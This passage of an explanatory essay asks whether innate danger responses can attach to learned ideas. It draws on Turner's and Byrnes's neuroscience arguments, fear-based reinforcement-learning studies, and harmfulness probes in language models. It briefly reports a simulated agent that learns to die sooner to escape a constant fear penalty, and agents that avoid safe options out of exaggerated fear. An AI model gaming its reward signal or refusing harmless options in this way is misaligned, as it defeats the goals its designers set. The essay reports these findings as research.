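The same problem arises when people cannot read a victim's distress. A fish on a hook has no facial expression that a person would recognise as fear, and a frightened adult may hide their fear.

A description of harm can partly substitute for seeing the victim. Blair notes that a word such as "murder" can become unpleasant through association, and that most people react physically when they imagine a frightening experience, although psychopathic people do not. A journalist who describes the people the factory made ill could therefore make the manager reluctant to approve the next discharge. But somebody first has to trace the illness to the factory, which takes medical records and statistics. A language model usually has only a written request, so its judgements of harm also have to rest on what people have written about consequences rather than on a victim's reaction.

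## Arguments about what can be specified before learning

An inherited aversion to frightened faces works only when a person sees such a face. Many dangers, like a tumour, a fraud and a cracked dam, have no visible sign in common, and a person can connect them only through a learned idea such as death or loss. Researchers disagree about whether genes could wire a person to react to such an idea. AI safety researchers have taken up the question because developers also want to attach a response to concepts that a network has not yet learned.

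### Turner's argument

In July 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly wire people to fear the idea of death. He began with the example of a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. The developer plans to train a neural network until it has a good model of the world, then use a program to count the trees in that model. The trained network will probably have some concept of a tree. But nobody can write the counting program before training, because nobody yet knows which parts of the network will represent that concept or how.

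Turner thinks the same problem arises in the brain. People learn what death is during their lives and probably store the idea in the cortex, where the fine connections are probably random at first. The cells that come to represent death will therefore differ from person to person, and even the broad area that handles language varies. An inherited circuit would have to connect to those cells to detect thoughts of death, but genes contain no information about where those cells will be.

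This problem doesn't arise with sensory signals from the eye, because the cells that carry them are in a predictable place and genes can connect a detector to those cells. Turner gives the example of a detector for cute faces that triggers a feeling of reward. The mouse's pathway from the eye to the colliculus, which responds to looming, is another such circuit.

Turner also thinks genes cannot directly wire detectors for many other ideas, such as thoughts about one's family, being cheated, or the difference between fact and fiction. He accepts that genes influence how people feel about all of these by shaping the whole brain indirectly, much as a developer shapes a network by choosing its training method and data. He denies only that genes can specify a circuit that fires only when a person has a particular abstract thought.

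The claim that the genome can't predict where an idea will form in the brain may be a weak point, because ideas might form in a regular arrangement, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. This is a good argument against a circuit that relies on a fixed location, but a weaker one against a circuit that finds an idea by its connections to other ideas, because those connections might survive a change in the brain's layout.

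The size of the human genome gives Turner some support. The genome has about three billion letters, each holding two bits of information, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is 0.00006 bits per connection, so genes cannot specify most of the brain's fine wiring one connection at a time. But this does not rule out any particular circuit, because short instructions can build a large, regular structure, and a single circuit for fearing death might need only a tiny fraction of the genome.

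Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- Evolution found a way to connect inherited circuits to learned ideas, and AI developers could do something similar.
- Evolution found a way, but developers cannot copy it.
- Genes do not directly address most of the ideas that matter to people.

He thought that either the first or the last possibility would be enormous news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If evolution found a method that developers can use, they should look for it. If genes do not address these ideas at all, people must come to love their families through simple inherited signals and learning, and developers might be able to give an AI system good values without first locating its concepts.

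Turner favoured the last possibility. He originally put the chance that evolution had produced a circuit that detects thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of Lorenz. These figures are personal judgements, and the critique is only loosely relevant to them. Lehrman showed that a seemingly innate behaviour can have a hidden developmental history, but development could still connect a fixed circuit to a learned idea.

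### Byrnes's two subsystems

People do react physically to words and thoughts, so if Turner is right, there must be an indirect route from inherited circuits to learned ideas. Steven Byrnes proposes one in his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, which follows rules that genes specify, and a Learning Subsystem, which starts untrained.

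The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and makes up less than a tenth of the brain. It follows specific rules, such as producing goosebumps when the body is cold. It also sends the signals that train the rest of the brain. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, striatum and amygdala. At first its outputs are useless, but it gradually builds a model of the world and learns to plan.

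Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse's visual cortex may eventually represent expanding dark shapes, but genes cannot determine which cells will do so. An inherited escape response therefore needs a separate detector, which the superior colliculus provides. The cortex is useful because it can learn things for which natural selection could not have produced a detector, such as the smell of one particular tree.

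The division is probably less sharp than this suggests. In the mice that Mederos and colleagues taught to ignore a looming disc, the lasting change was in a deep region outside the cortex. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who supports Byrnes's approach, accepts in an essay for Asterisk that steering circuits can change somewhat, though much less than the cortex.

Byrnes's model also has to explain how fixed rules can respond to learned ideas, which he calls the "symbol grounding problem". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes everything a person knows as "a zillion unlabeled data entries" in the cortex. If a friend reports a compliment, some pattern among these entries has to produce pride, although no inherited rule refers to friends or compliments.

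His solution is a set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors, each of which predicts a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. As Marblestone describes them, one might predict crying and another "I'm about to flee a looming predator", and there may be hundreds or thousands. An assessor can use anything in the learned model of the world, including a memory or a plan. When its prediction differs from what the Steering Subsystem does, it strengthens the inputs that would have improved the prediction and weakens those that made it worse.

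An assessor's output travels along a fixed route back to the Steering Subsystem, so genes can specify what should happen when the "flee" assessor becomes active, even though they cannot specify which ideas will activate it. This account is consistent with Turner's claim about where learned ideas form, but it shows how inherited rules can respond to those ideas.

The Steering Subsystem can accept a prediction or override it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines a young child meeting an unfamiliar adult. Inherited circuits detect an adult and produce fear, since there is no prediction of safety. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the assessors learn to predict that the child will be relaxed. At the next meeting, that prediction stops the inherited circuits from producing fear. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in using the model,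 not as an established account of how children behave.

### From an expanding shadow to the word "hawk"

Suppose a hawk swoops at a child on a hillside. The expanding shape triggers an inherited alarm, and the child ducks. At that moment, the child's cortex represents the bird and, less strongly, the hillside. An assessor that learns to predict the alarm would then give some weight to both.

The learning rule from Stussi's work can be extended to several ideas at once. Let *a* be how active an idea is and *w* the weight that the assessor gives it. The assessor's prediction *P* is the sum of *a* × *w* over all the active ideas. Let *R* be 1 if the alarm occurs and 0 if it does not. With a learning rate of 0.3, each weight then changes by

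0.3 × *a* × (*R* − *P*).

Suppose the bird has an activity of 1 and the hillside 0.2, because the child is focusing mostly on the bird. The table shows the weights after three attacks and then five quiet visits. During the quiet visits, the child sees no bird and thinks about the hillside, which now has an activity of 1.

| Experience | Weight of the bird | Weight of the hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0 | 0 |
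| After one attack | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| After two attacks | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| After three attacks | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| After five quiet visits | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The child then learns the word "hawk" from a picture book. Nothing expands overhead during the lesson, but the child connects the word with the idea of the bird. If hearing "hawk" later activates that idea at 0.6 of full strength, the assessor will predict an alarm of about 0.39. That might be enough to make the child look up but not run.

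The numbers are invented, but the steps show how a warning in words could use a circuit that responds only to expansion. The word could also prepare the child for a hawk that is still too far away to loom. But the assessor can learn from the alarm only after it has occurred at least once, and the child has to connect the word with something that came before the alarm.

A critic in the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that this kind of learning would make people afraid of everything present during a fright. For example, someone frightened by a spider landing on an exercise bike in a basement would come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that the sight of a spider forces attention onto it, so the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the assessor learns. He accepted that the person would also learn a slight fear of the bike and the basement. After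 one event, this fear may be too small to notice, and later harmless encounters would remove it. Five frights from spiders on five bikes in different places could produce a noticeable fear of bikes.

In the example, the hillside's low activity represents this effect of attention. Without that effect, the hillside would gain as much weight as the bird. The reply is plausible and fits the evidence that snakes and spiders attract attention early in life. But it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can measure attention separately, because almost any pattern of learned fear could result from some pattern of attention.

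### Inherited cues as teachers

Critics of Turner argue that evolution solved the problem by using crude inherited cues to train more precise detectors. The best-known example is imprinting. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns the appearance of a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then follows it. Goslings can also imprint on boots and boxes, so the inherited description of a mother must be very rough.

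In Byrnes's model, a simple detector in the gosling's optic tectum trains an assessor to recognise whatever object is present during those hours. Learning then stops, and the assessor keeps responding to that object. Jacob Cannell, who has written about the brain as a general learning machine, calls this "proxy matching". He suggests that loud sounds and fast, large movements could teach an animal about danger in the same way. The method is reliable only if the animal grows up in a fairly normal environment, as the goslings that follow boots show.

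Turner replied that imprinting does not require access to a learned idea, because the animal can see the inherited cue. He also asked what cue could reliably teach someone the idea of being cheated, and found every candidate implausible. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a solution. Both accept that an inherited cue can lead to a response to a learned concept, but Turner denies that this specifies the concept in advance. That is fair, but the cue may still give an animal much of the protection that a concept specified in advance would.

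A chain of cues might support more learning than a single cue. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. Such events usually involve hands, so the infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then combine hand recognition with an inherited face detector to learn to follow someone's gaze. The model shows that simple cues can lead to a fairly abstract skill, but not that infants learn this way or that a similar chain could lead to the idea of death.

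Another proposal is that genes could specify a concept by examples. Death follows severe illness, resembles sleep and leaves an animal unable to act, so an inherited mechanism might search for whichever cells respond to all of these. Turner answers that illness and powerlessness are learned concepts too, so genes would have the same difficulty specifying them. Another reply is that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and is not a long sleep. If genes attached fear directly to the concept of death, children should become afraid as soon as they understood it. They might instead come to fear death because it would prevent everything else they want.

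### Signals from the body

Animals regulated hunger, temperature and reactions to danger long before mammals had a cortex. Some critics say Turner's essay overlooks these older systems. As the cortex learns about the world, it also learns to predict interoceptive signals, which reflect the body's internal state. For example, someone who imagines an armed attacker may feel their heart race. On this view, learning about attackers includes learning how the body reacts to them, so the learned idea of an attacker is already connected to an inherited alarm.

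Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence shows that the connection extends to abstract ideas. The proposal is close to Byrnes's, since both rely on learned predictions of inherited reactions. It could explain why a written threat can cause fear, but it has the same limitation as the hawk example. A colourless gas that causes no discomfort until it is too late produces no bodily reaction to learn from. A person can still come to fear the gas by learning that it kills, if other experiences have already made death frightening.

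### Miller's critique

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised Turner's argument in October 2022. By then, Turner and Quintin Pope had made it part of "shard theory", which holds that people build their values through learning, starting from fairly simple inherited reward circuits. Miller replied that genes don't need to find the idea of death in a finished brain, because gene variants build slightly different brains and natural selection keeps the variants whose carriers leave more descendants. The genome builds hands and immune systems even though nobody can read off from it how it does so. Miller concluded that failing to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death is no evidence that they can't.

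Miller's comparison with building a hand is a good reason to doubt that the mechanism is impossible, but Turner had not ruled it out completely, as his percentages show. He also answered that he was asking how a growing brain could connect an inherited circuit to the right idea, not disputing what selection can favour. Building a hand does not raise this question, because it does not require locating something the owner learned years after birth. The comparison therefore shows that development can be very complicated, but not how it overcomes this obstacle.

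Miller also cites evidence on heritability, the share of variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Political values have a heritability of about 40%. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory implies instead that genetic influence should fade as people learn.

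Byrnes is not surprised that heritability increases with age, since people who inherit different sources of satisfaction may take years to find the friends, work and beliefs that suit them. Genes would then influence adults more than children without specifying any belief. Heritability is equally compatible with an inherited detector for a particular idea, so it cannot settle the argument. Turner points out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although he doubts that genes specify a circuit for mathematics. A gene that changed only how people think about death, without affecting their senses, general anxiety or other ideas, would be much stronger evidence for Miller's side.

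The animal experiments fit Turner's account but are a weak test of it. The inherited responses they studied depend on things an animal can sense directly, such as an expanding shape, a smell or another animal's distress. Researchers chose these stimuli partly because they can present them to a naive animal. They could hardly do the same with an abstract idea such as death, so the absence of abstract triggers from the experiments is only weak evidence that none exist.

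### The case for copying the design

Marblestone argues that AI researchers should study how the brain trains itself. He thinks they have largely mastered network structure and the rules for learning from errors, but have explored too few of the signals that determine what a network learns. The brain seems to have many such signals. He hopes that understanding the signals behind human kindness could help developers create similar motives in AI systems.

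Byrnes draws some of his evidence from anatomy. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of mice contain a disproportionately large share of the brain's cell types. We would expect this if, as Byrnes proposes, those regions contain many specialised rules while the cortex repeats a more general learning mechanism. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so their variety of cells could have other causes.

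Songbirds provide more direct evidence that the brain can create its own training signals. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to or further from the remembered song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the circuit suppresses these error signals. The bird therefore judges its singing against a learned standard, and how it does so depends on the situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Both findings support the existence of many specialised teaching signals, though neither shows that human kindness depends on Thought Assessors.

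Copying the human design would not guarantee kindness. Byrnes proposes that thinking about another person's feelings briefly activates assessors trained on one's own feelings, and that an inherited rule then makes a friend's suffering unpleasant but an enemy's suffering pleasant. The same ability to recognise distress could therefore produce either compassion or spite. Even a compassionate person may avoid thinking about a suffering friend because the thought is unpleasant, and an AI system trained in this way might do the same.

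Pierre Baldi and Charbel-Raphael Segerie also treat inherited empathy as a first layer of protection against dangerous intelligence. They call building something similar into AI systems an open problem. They think evolution's partial success gives some hope that developers could do at least as well. They add that human societies rely on many other layers, including parents, laws and police, so inherited empathy has evidently not been enough on its own.

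Marblestone is cautious about applying the comparison to current AI. Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn continuously and to plan with a model of the world, under the control of something like a Steering Subsystem. Developers do not train language models this way. Marblestone writes that if large language models can become capable enough without these features, Byrnes's model has little bearing on AI safety. He also warns that even if we understood perfectly how the human brain steers itself, we might not know how to steer a superintelligence.

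### What designers can do that genes cannot

Turner's argument concerns what someone can specify before learning begins, but AI developers can also look inside a network after it has learned. Baldi and Segerie point out that researchers can run far more controlled experiments on artificial networks than on brains, and have much finer control over a model's training data than parents have over a child's experience.

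Developers can also explain in words what they are looking for. They can write examples of dangerous and safe requests, label them, and record the network's activity as it processes each one. A linear probe then learns a weight for each part of that activity, so that the weighted total separates the dangerous requests from the safe ones. Byrnes compares some of his assessors to linear probes, because both find a learned concept by its correlation with a known signal. Researchers can use such probes to look for a direction that represents harmfulness in a language model, even though nobody could have written the tree-counting program in advance.

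A probe can go wrong in the same way as a gosling that follows a boot. If most of the dangerous training examples mention weapons, the probe may learn to detect weapons. It would miss a polite request for help with fraud and flag a question about a museum's swords. More varied examples would help, but the developers have to think of them.

The network may also change. A comment on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that if learned concepts shift, an assessor has to keep learning or it will become less accurate. This is a problem for the imprinting example, where the assessor stops learning after a few hours. Byrnes has argued that adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, so the brain's way of representing concepts must remain fairly stable after early childhood. An AI system that learns much faster may not have this stability. A probe fitted to a language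 model has this problem only if somebody trains the model further.

Evolution had far more trials than any developer will have. Suppose a gene variant makes an animal 1% more likely to leave descendants, perhaps because it runs from looming shapes slightly sooner. Ignoring chance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, so the variant takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one animal in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. In a population of 10,000, that is about 14 million lives. A response that fails in some animals can still spread if it helps on average, whereas one failure of a very powerful AI system could be a disaster. Turner notes that developers cannot create many such systems and select the ones that have good effects on the world.

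Natural selection can also act on dangers that a developer's labels may miss. A developer who doesn't know that a chemical is poisonous will label a request for it as safe, and a probe trained on that label will learn the error. If the chemical had, for thousands of generations, killed animals that approached its smell, selection could have favoured those that avoided the smell, even though no animal understood the danger. A developer can correct the label as soon as somebody discovers the danger, but selection can act only after many animals have died.

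## Artificial agents built or trained to avoid danger

Researchers can control everything an artificial agent inherits and experiences, which they can never do with an animal. This lets them test whether a proposed mechanism is enough to produce protective behaviour, although success does not show that animals use it. They also decide what counts as a danger in the agent's world, so simulations rarely contain hazards that nobody thought of.

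### Two opposite collision detectors

The fruit fly's LPLC2 neurons respond when the edges of an object spread outwards. In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning to predict collisions is enough to produce this design. They trained small artificial networks to distinguish objects on a collision course from objects that would miss narrowly or widely, objects moving away, and whole scenes that rotated, as they do when a fly turns. The training included no recordings from flies.

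Each detector in a network covered a patch of the visual field 60 degrees across. It received the strength of upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion at points 5 degrees apart. Training adjusted 56 weights, which determined how strongly motion at each point excited or inhibited the detector. The researchers used the same pattern of weights for all four directions, rotated to match each one, and let training determine the pattern.

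The training started from 200 random sets of weights. Roughly 5% to 15% of the runs failed, ending with every weight close to zero. The others reached one of two nearly opposite solutions. In the outward solution, motion away from the centre of the patch excites the detector and motion towards the centre inhibits it, as in the fly. In the inward solution, the effects are reversed.

An inward detector can help predict collisions, even though an object approaching it head-on makes it less active, because it responds to objects that approach from 30 to 90 degrees away from its centre. In training, colliding objects came equally often from every direction, so the share that came from within an angle θ of a detector's centre was (1 − cos θ)/2, or about 7% for 30 degrees and 50% for 90 degrees. About 43% of collisions therefore came from the zone that excites an inward detector, and only 7% from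 the zone that excites an outward one. When a network had just one detector, the inward solution performed better.

This advantage shrank in larger networks, whose detectors together covered every direction. With more than 32 detectors, both solutions were almost perfect. In a version with a different form of inhibition, about half the single-detector runs produced the outward solution, compared with nearly 90% of runs with 256 detectors. The outward solution also did better when the scene rotated during an approach. The task therefore favours certain patterns of edge motion, but the number of detectors, their wiring and the training scenes influence which pattern a network learns, so two networks can pass the same test by detecting opposite features.

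Although the approaching objects in training were all spheres, the outward networks responded to expanding bars much as real LPLC2 neurons do. This is some evidence that the feature carries over to unfamiliar shapes. The training was also unrealistic in that a quarter of the examples were collisions, far more than a fly would meet, and a missed collision counted as no worse than a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues point out that a needless jump harms a fly much less than a collision does, but say it is unclear how to weight the two.

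A designer can also build in a looming detector without any training. *Robustness of Bio-Inspired Visual Systems for Collision Prediction in Critical Robot Traffic* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes small wheeled robots that ran models of two locust neurons that respond to approaching objects. The program multiplied the two models' outputs, so a robot normally braked only if both responded strongly. Five or ten robots drove around miniature roads, each with a camera as its only collision sensor.

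With five robots and no traffic lights, 81 of 425 encounters ended in a crash, a success rate of 81%. Traffic lights raised this to 93%. Without the lights, robots avoided a crash in 71% of encounters at junctions and 92% elsewhere, probably because a robot crossing from the side gives little warning. The researchers counted an encounter whenever a robot stopped, and a success whenever it stopped far enough from the others. A robot that braked for no reason would therefore count as a success, so these figures do not measure how often the detector raised false alarms.

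### Learning from catastrophes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It usually has to fall off a cliff to learn that cliffs are dangerous, and it may have to learn this repeatedly. Once it avoids the cliff, it gains no new experience of falling, so as its network adapts to more recent experience, it can forget the danger and fall again.

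Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is near. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it as examples of danger and states from further back as examples of safety. The fear model learns to tell the two groups apart. Because the dangerous examples are stored separately, later uneventful experience does not push them out.

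The agent keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose it takes an action, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′. Leaving aside the usual discount for later rewards, an ordinary agent would move its estimate towards *r* plus the value of the best action available in *s*′. With intrinsic fear, it moves the estimate towards

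*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ × *F*(*s*′),

where *F*(*s*′) is the fear model's output and λ, the fear factor, sets how much fear counts.

Suppose a shortcut along a cliff has a value of 10 and a fear score of 0.8, while a longer path has a value of 7 and a fear score of 0.05. The agent subtracts λ times the fear score from each value. If λ is 2, the results are 8.4 for the shortcut and 6.9 for the longer path, so the agent takes the shortcut. If λ is 5, they are 6 and 6.75, so it takes the longer path. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero, which limits the fear model's influence before it has learned much.

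The fear model signals danger when a situation resembles those that came shortly before earlier catastrophes. The signal can generalize to similar situations, but somebody has to define what a catastrophe is, and the model has nothing to learn from until the agent has suffered at least one. This makes it closer to fear conditioning than to an innate response.

### An evolved instinct

Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, tried to give agents something more like an innate response. Each of their 480 simulated agents had a policy network that learned during the agent's life and an instinct network that stayed fixed. An agent started in the middle of a flat area with four hazard zones and had to learn to reach one of four goals that it couldn't see, guided only by a reward for getting closer. It lost 10 points for every step inside a hazard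 zone.

The best tenth of the agents became the parents of the next generation. Mutations changed the instinct network and the starting weights of the policy network, but offspring did not inherit what a parent's policy had learned. The instinct network could override the policy in whole or in part:

movement = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *i*,

where *p* is the policy's movement and the instinct network chooses both its own movement, *i*, and a number *s* between 0 and 1. For example, if the policy would move the agent 0.08 units towards a hazard, and the instinct network sets *s* to 0.25 and *i* to 0.04 units the other way, the agent backs away by 0.01.

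After evolution, the researchers tested how well agents learned to reach the goals and how often they broke the safety rule on the way.

| Agent | Score for approaching the goal (closer to zero is better) | Average hazard violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| The same agent with its instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Policy that evolved without an instinct network | −11.3 | 0.03 |
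| Untrained policy with evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Untrained policy without instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The instinct network more than halved the violations of an untrained policy. But agents that had evolved without one avoided the hazards just as well, so it wasn't necessary for safety. Its advantage was that it let agents reach the goals while staying safe. The score adds up an agent's distance from the goal over up to 20 steps, so an agent that never moved would score about −12.7. Agents without an instinct network did little better than this on average, though their scores varied widely.

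It is unclear what the instinct network detected. Its inputs included eight readings of the distance to nearby hazards, which could have supported a general rule such as "turn away from a hazard's edge". They also included the agent's exact position. Since the hazards were in the same places during evolution and testing, the network could have memorised their locations. Moving the hazards before the test would have separated these explanations, but Grbic and Risi assumed the hazards would stay the same.

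The instinct also had drawbacks. In a world without hazards, agents with an instinct network took more generations to master the task than agents without one. In the hazardous world, agents early in evolution kept out of the zones but reached none of the goals, because one step in a zone lost them far more than they could gain by getting closer to a goal.

### Costs based on remembered danger

More recent methods compare an agent's current situation with stored examples of danger. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that try to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. It reports that such agents consistently underestimate this cost.

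An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty tends to choose one whose penalty it has underestimated. Suppose two actions each have a true penalty of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. Both estimates are 12 only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower one is 8, so the agent expects an average penalty of 9 but receives 10.

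To correct this, the researchers stored states in which an agent had recently incurred a cost and added an extra cost to any state that resembled them. They compare the store to flashbulb memory, people's vivid recall of shocking events. The algorithm finds the ten stored states nearest to the current one and calculates

extra cost = √(sum of 0.001/(*d*² + 0.001)),

where *d* is the distance to each. If all ten are 0.1 away, the extra cost is 0.95. It falls to 0.49 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.25 at 0.4, so doubling the distance roughly halves it. At long range, it therefore fades much more slowly than fear does under Shepard's law. The algorithm then rescales the extra cost, and gives it less weight when the agent starts to overestimate danger.

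In simulations, agents steered around hazards or ran under a speed limit. Those with the memory broke the limits less often than agents trained by four other methods, and generally earned similar or greater rewards. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory with a fixed extra penalty, agents earned lower rewards, and a penalty of 5 led to more violations than a penalty of 3. General caution therefore worked less well than knowing where the danger was.

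The distances in this method approximately reflect differences in the agent's raw state, such as its sensor readings. Two situations that are dangerous for the same reason could produce very different readings, so remembering one would do little to help the agent avoid the other. The agents also received exact information from the simulator about which states were unsafe, and they faced the same kinds of hazard throughout. The results show that memory can make a known danger easier to avoid, but the experiments did not include unfamiliar dangers.

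### Fear of the unfamiliar in self-driving

A danger signal can also respond to unfamiliarity itself. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving agent with several networks that predict what will happen next. They define its fear as

fear = β × *c* + (1 − β) × *u*,

where *c* is the predicted chance of a safety violation, *u* is the networks' uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert driver takes over, and the agent later learns from what the expert did. The expert may be a person or another program. The threshold drops when recent events have surprised the agent.

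Suppose β is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. On a familiar road where *c* and *u* are both 0.1, fear is 0.1 and the agent keeps driving. On a strange road, *c* might still be 0.1 because nothing resembles a past collision, but if *u* is 0.7, fear rises to 0.4 and the expert takes over. Fish that live with frequent danger show a similar neophobia.

One weakness of the uncertainty measure is that it averages the error each network estimates for its own predictions, and does not measure how much the networks' predictions differ. Networks trained on the same data could all make wrong predictions about something new while estimating little error.

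Hu and colleagues tested the agent in more varied conditions than the earlier studies did. In one test, they trained agents on 400 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo and held back another 100. They also created adversarial versions, in which other vehicles behaved more dangerously, for instance by cutting in. The table gives collision rates in the held-back scenes.

| Agent | Normal scenes | Adversarial scenes |
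|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| An earlier fear-based method | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The held-back scenes were new, but the agent had trained on similar dangers. A harder test used a situation the agent had never encountered, in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. A standard agent still had collisions after long training, while the fearful agent called on the expert and gradually learned to handle the situation without help. This experiment measured improvement over many encounters, but the most informative result in studies of naive mice is their response to the first disc. A fair test of innate-like recognition would count how often the alarm came in time on the first encounter.

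It is also hard to separate the benefit of fear from the benefit of expert help. In another test, the agent adapted to a new route faster than its rivals, but its expert had already trained on that route and the rivals had no expert. A trial with a real wheeled robot was fairer because the rival method also used expert corrections. The robot trained with fear reached its goal in all 80 attempts, while the rival succeeded in 70. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, which are two of the times a driver would most need it.

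### Agents that avoid safe options

An agent that fears too readily can miss the benefits of safe actions, much as people with anxiety disorders may avoid harmless places. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated world called Sidewalk, where death ends an episode but brings no penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that dying is bad. The researchers gave their agent a memory of 38 short sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. They compare this memory to a parent's warning, because the agent can learn from it without dying.

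The agent's memory network compared its last three views with the stored sequences. If the views resembled an approach to danger closely enough, the agent received a penalty. Lowering the threshold extended the penalty to less exact matches.

| Agent | Average length of an episode (maximum 150 steps) | Average fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | −6.2 |
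| Medium threshold (0.60) | 135 | −3.6 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | −9.5 |
| Fear based on a single view | 61 | −29.6 |

Agents with low and medium thresholds stayed alive longer than the fearless agent. Sanchez and colleagues liken the low-threshold agent's behaviour to generalized anxiety disorder, because it avoided danger but seldom found the goal. But the average reward for reaching the goal was close to zero at every setting, including no fear, whereas a method that started from a known good policy had earned about 0.77. The experiment therefore can't show how much useful behaviour fear prevented, because the fearless agent earned almost no reward either. It also tested the agents only on the danger represented in their memory.

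The agent that judged danger from a single view failed in a more surprising way, by learning to die sooner. Its fear signal was always slightly active, so it lost about half a point per step, and dying stopped the penalty. If an agent can't escape a fear signal by reaching safety, the signal may make the danger itself attractive.

A lasting memory of harm can also produce something like a phobia. In *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a simulated agent searches a ten-by-ten grid for food. It can see where all the food is but not which pieces are poisoned. Eating poisoned food leaves an unpleasant memory attached to cells on the grid, and the agent's planner counts these memories as extra distance when it evaluates possible routes.

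In one case, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that was 10 moves away. In another, it walked five moves to one piece of food when a different piece was four moves away. These two small detours show that such avoidance can happen, but not how common or serious it would be. A detour is reasonable while the memory still predicts danger. In this world, though, food disappears once the agent eats it and new food appears elsewhere, so the agent can remember poison that is no longer there.

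Avoidance can make a fear like this persist, because an agent that always takes the detour never has the harmless visits that would extinguish it. Howard suggests retesting options the agent has learned to avoid, which resembles exposure therapy for people with phobias. Retesting makes sense only where the agent could survive being wrong, so it would not help with the fatal dangers that Sanchez and colleagues wanted their agent to learn about in advance.

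## Tests of harm recognition in language models

Harm is harder to define for a language model than for a driving agent, whose designers can specify exactly what counts as a collision. A language model usually encounters harm in a written request, and nothing in the wording reliably marks a request as harmful. Researchers can test whether the network's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. They can also leave one kind of harm out of the training data and then test whether the model recognizes it, which is the closest they have come to showing a looming disc to a mouse that has never seen one.

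### Finding a harmfulness direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers called an activation represents each token in its context. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones through the model and record the activation at the same layer and the same point in each. They average the activations within each group and subtract one average from the other:

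*v* = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / length of the difference.

The resulting linear direction, *v*, points from the harmless group towards the harmful one. To score a new request, researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in *v* and add up the products. This score, called the projection, measures how far the request lies along that direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the harmless mean is (1, 2) and the harmful mean is (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

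| Activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean (1, 2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 | 2.2 |
| Harmful mean (4, 6) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 | 7.2 |
| Request A (3, 5) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 | 5.8 |
| Request B (−3, 5) | 0.6 × −3 + 0.8 × 5 | 2.2 |

Request A counts as harmful if the threshold is 4.7, halfway between the two means. Request B's activation is as far from the harmless mean as the harmful mean is, but it gets the same score as the average harmless request because the difference is perpendicular to *v*, and the projection measures only differences along *v*. A new kind of harm could also differ in this way, so a direction that perfectly separates known harms from harmless requests may still miss it.

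### Separating harmfulness from refusal

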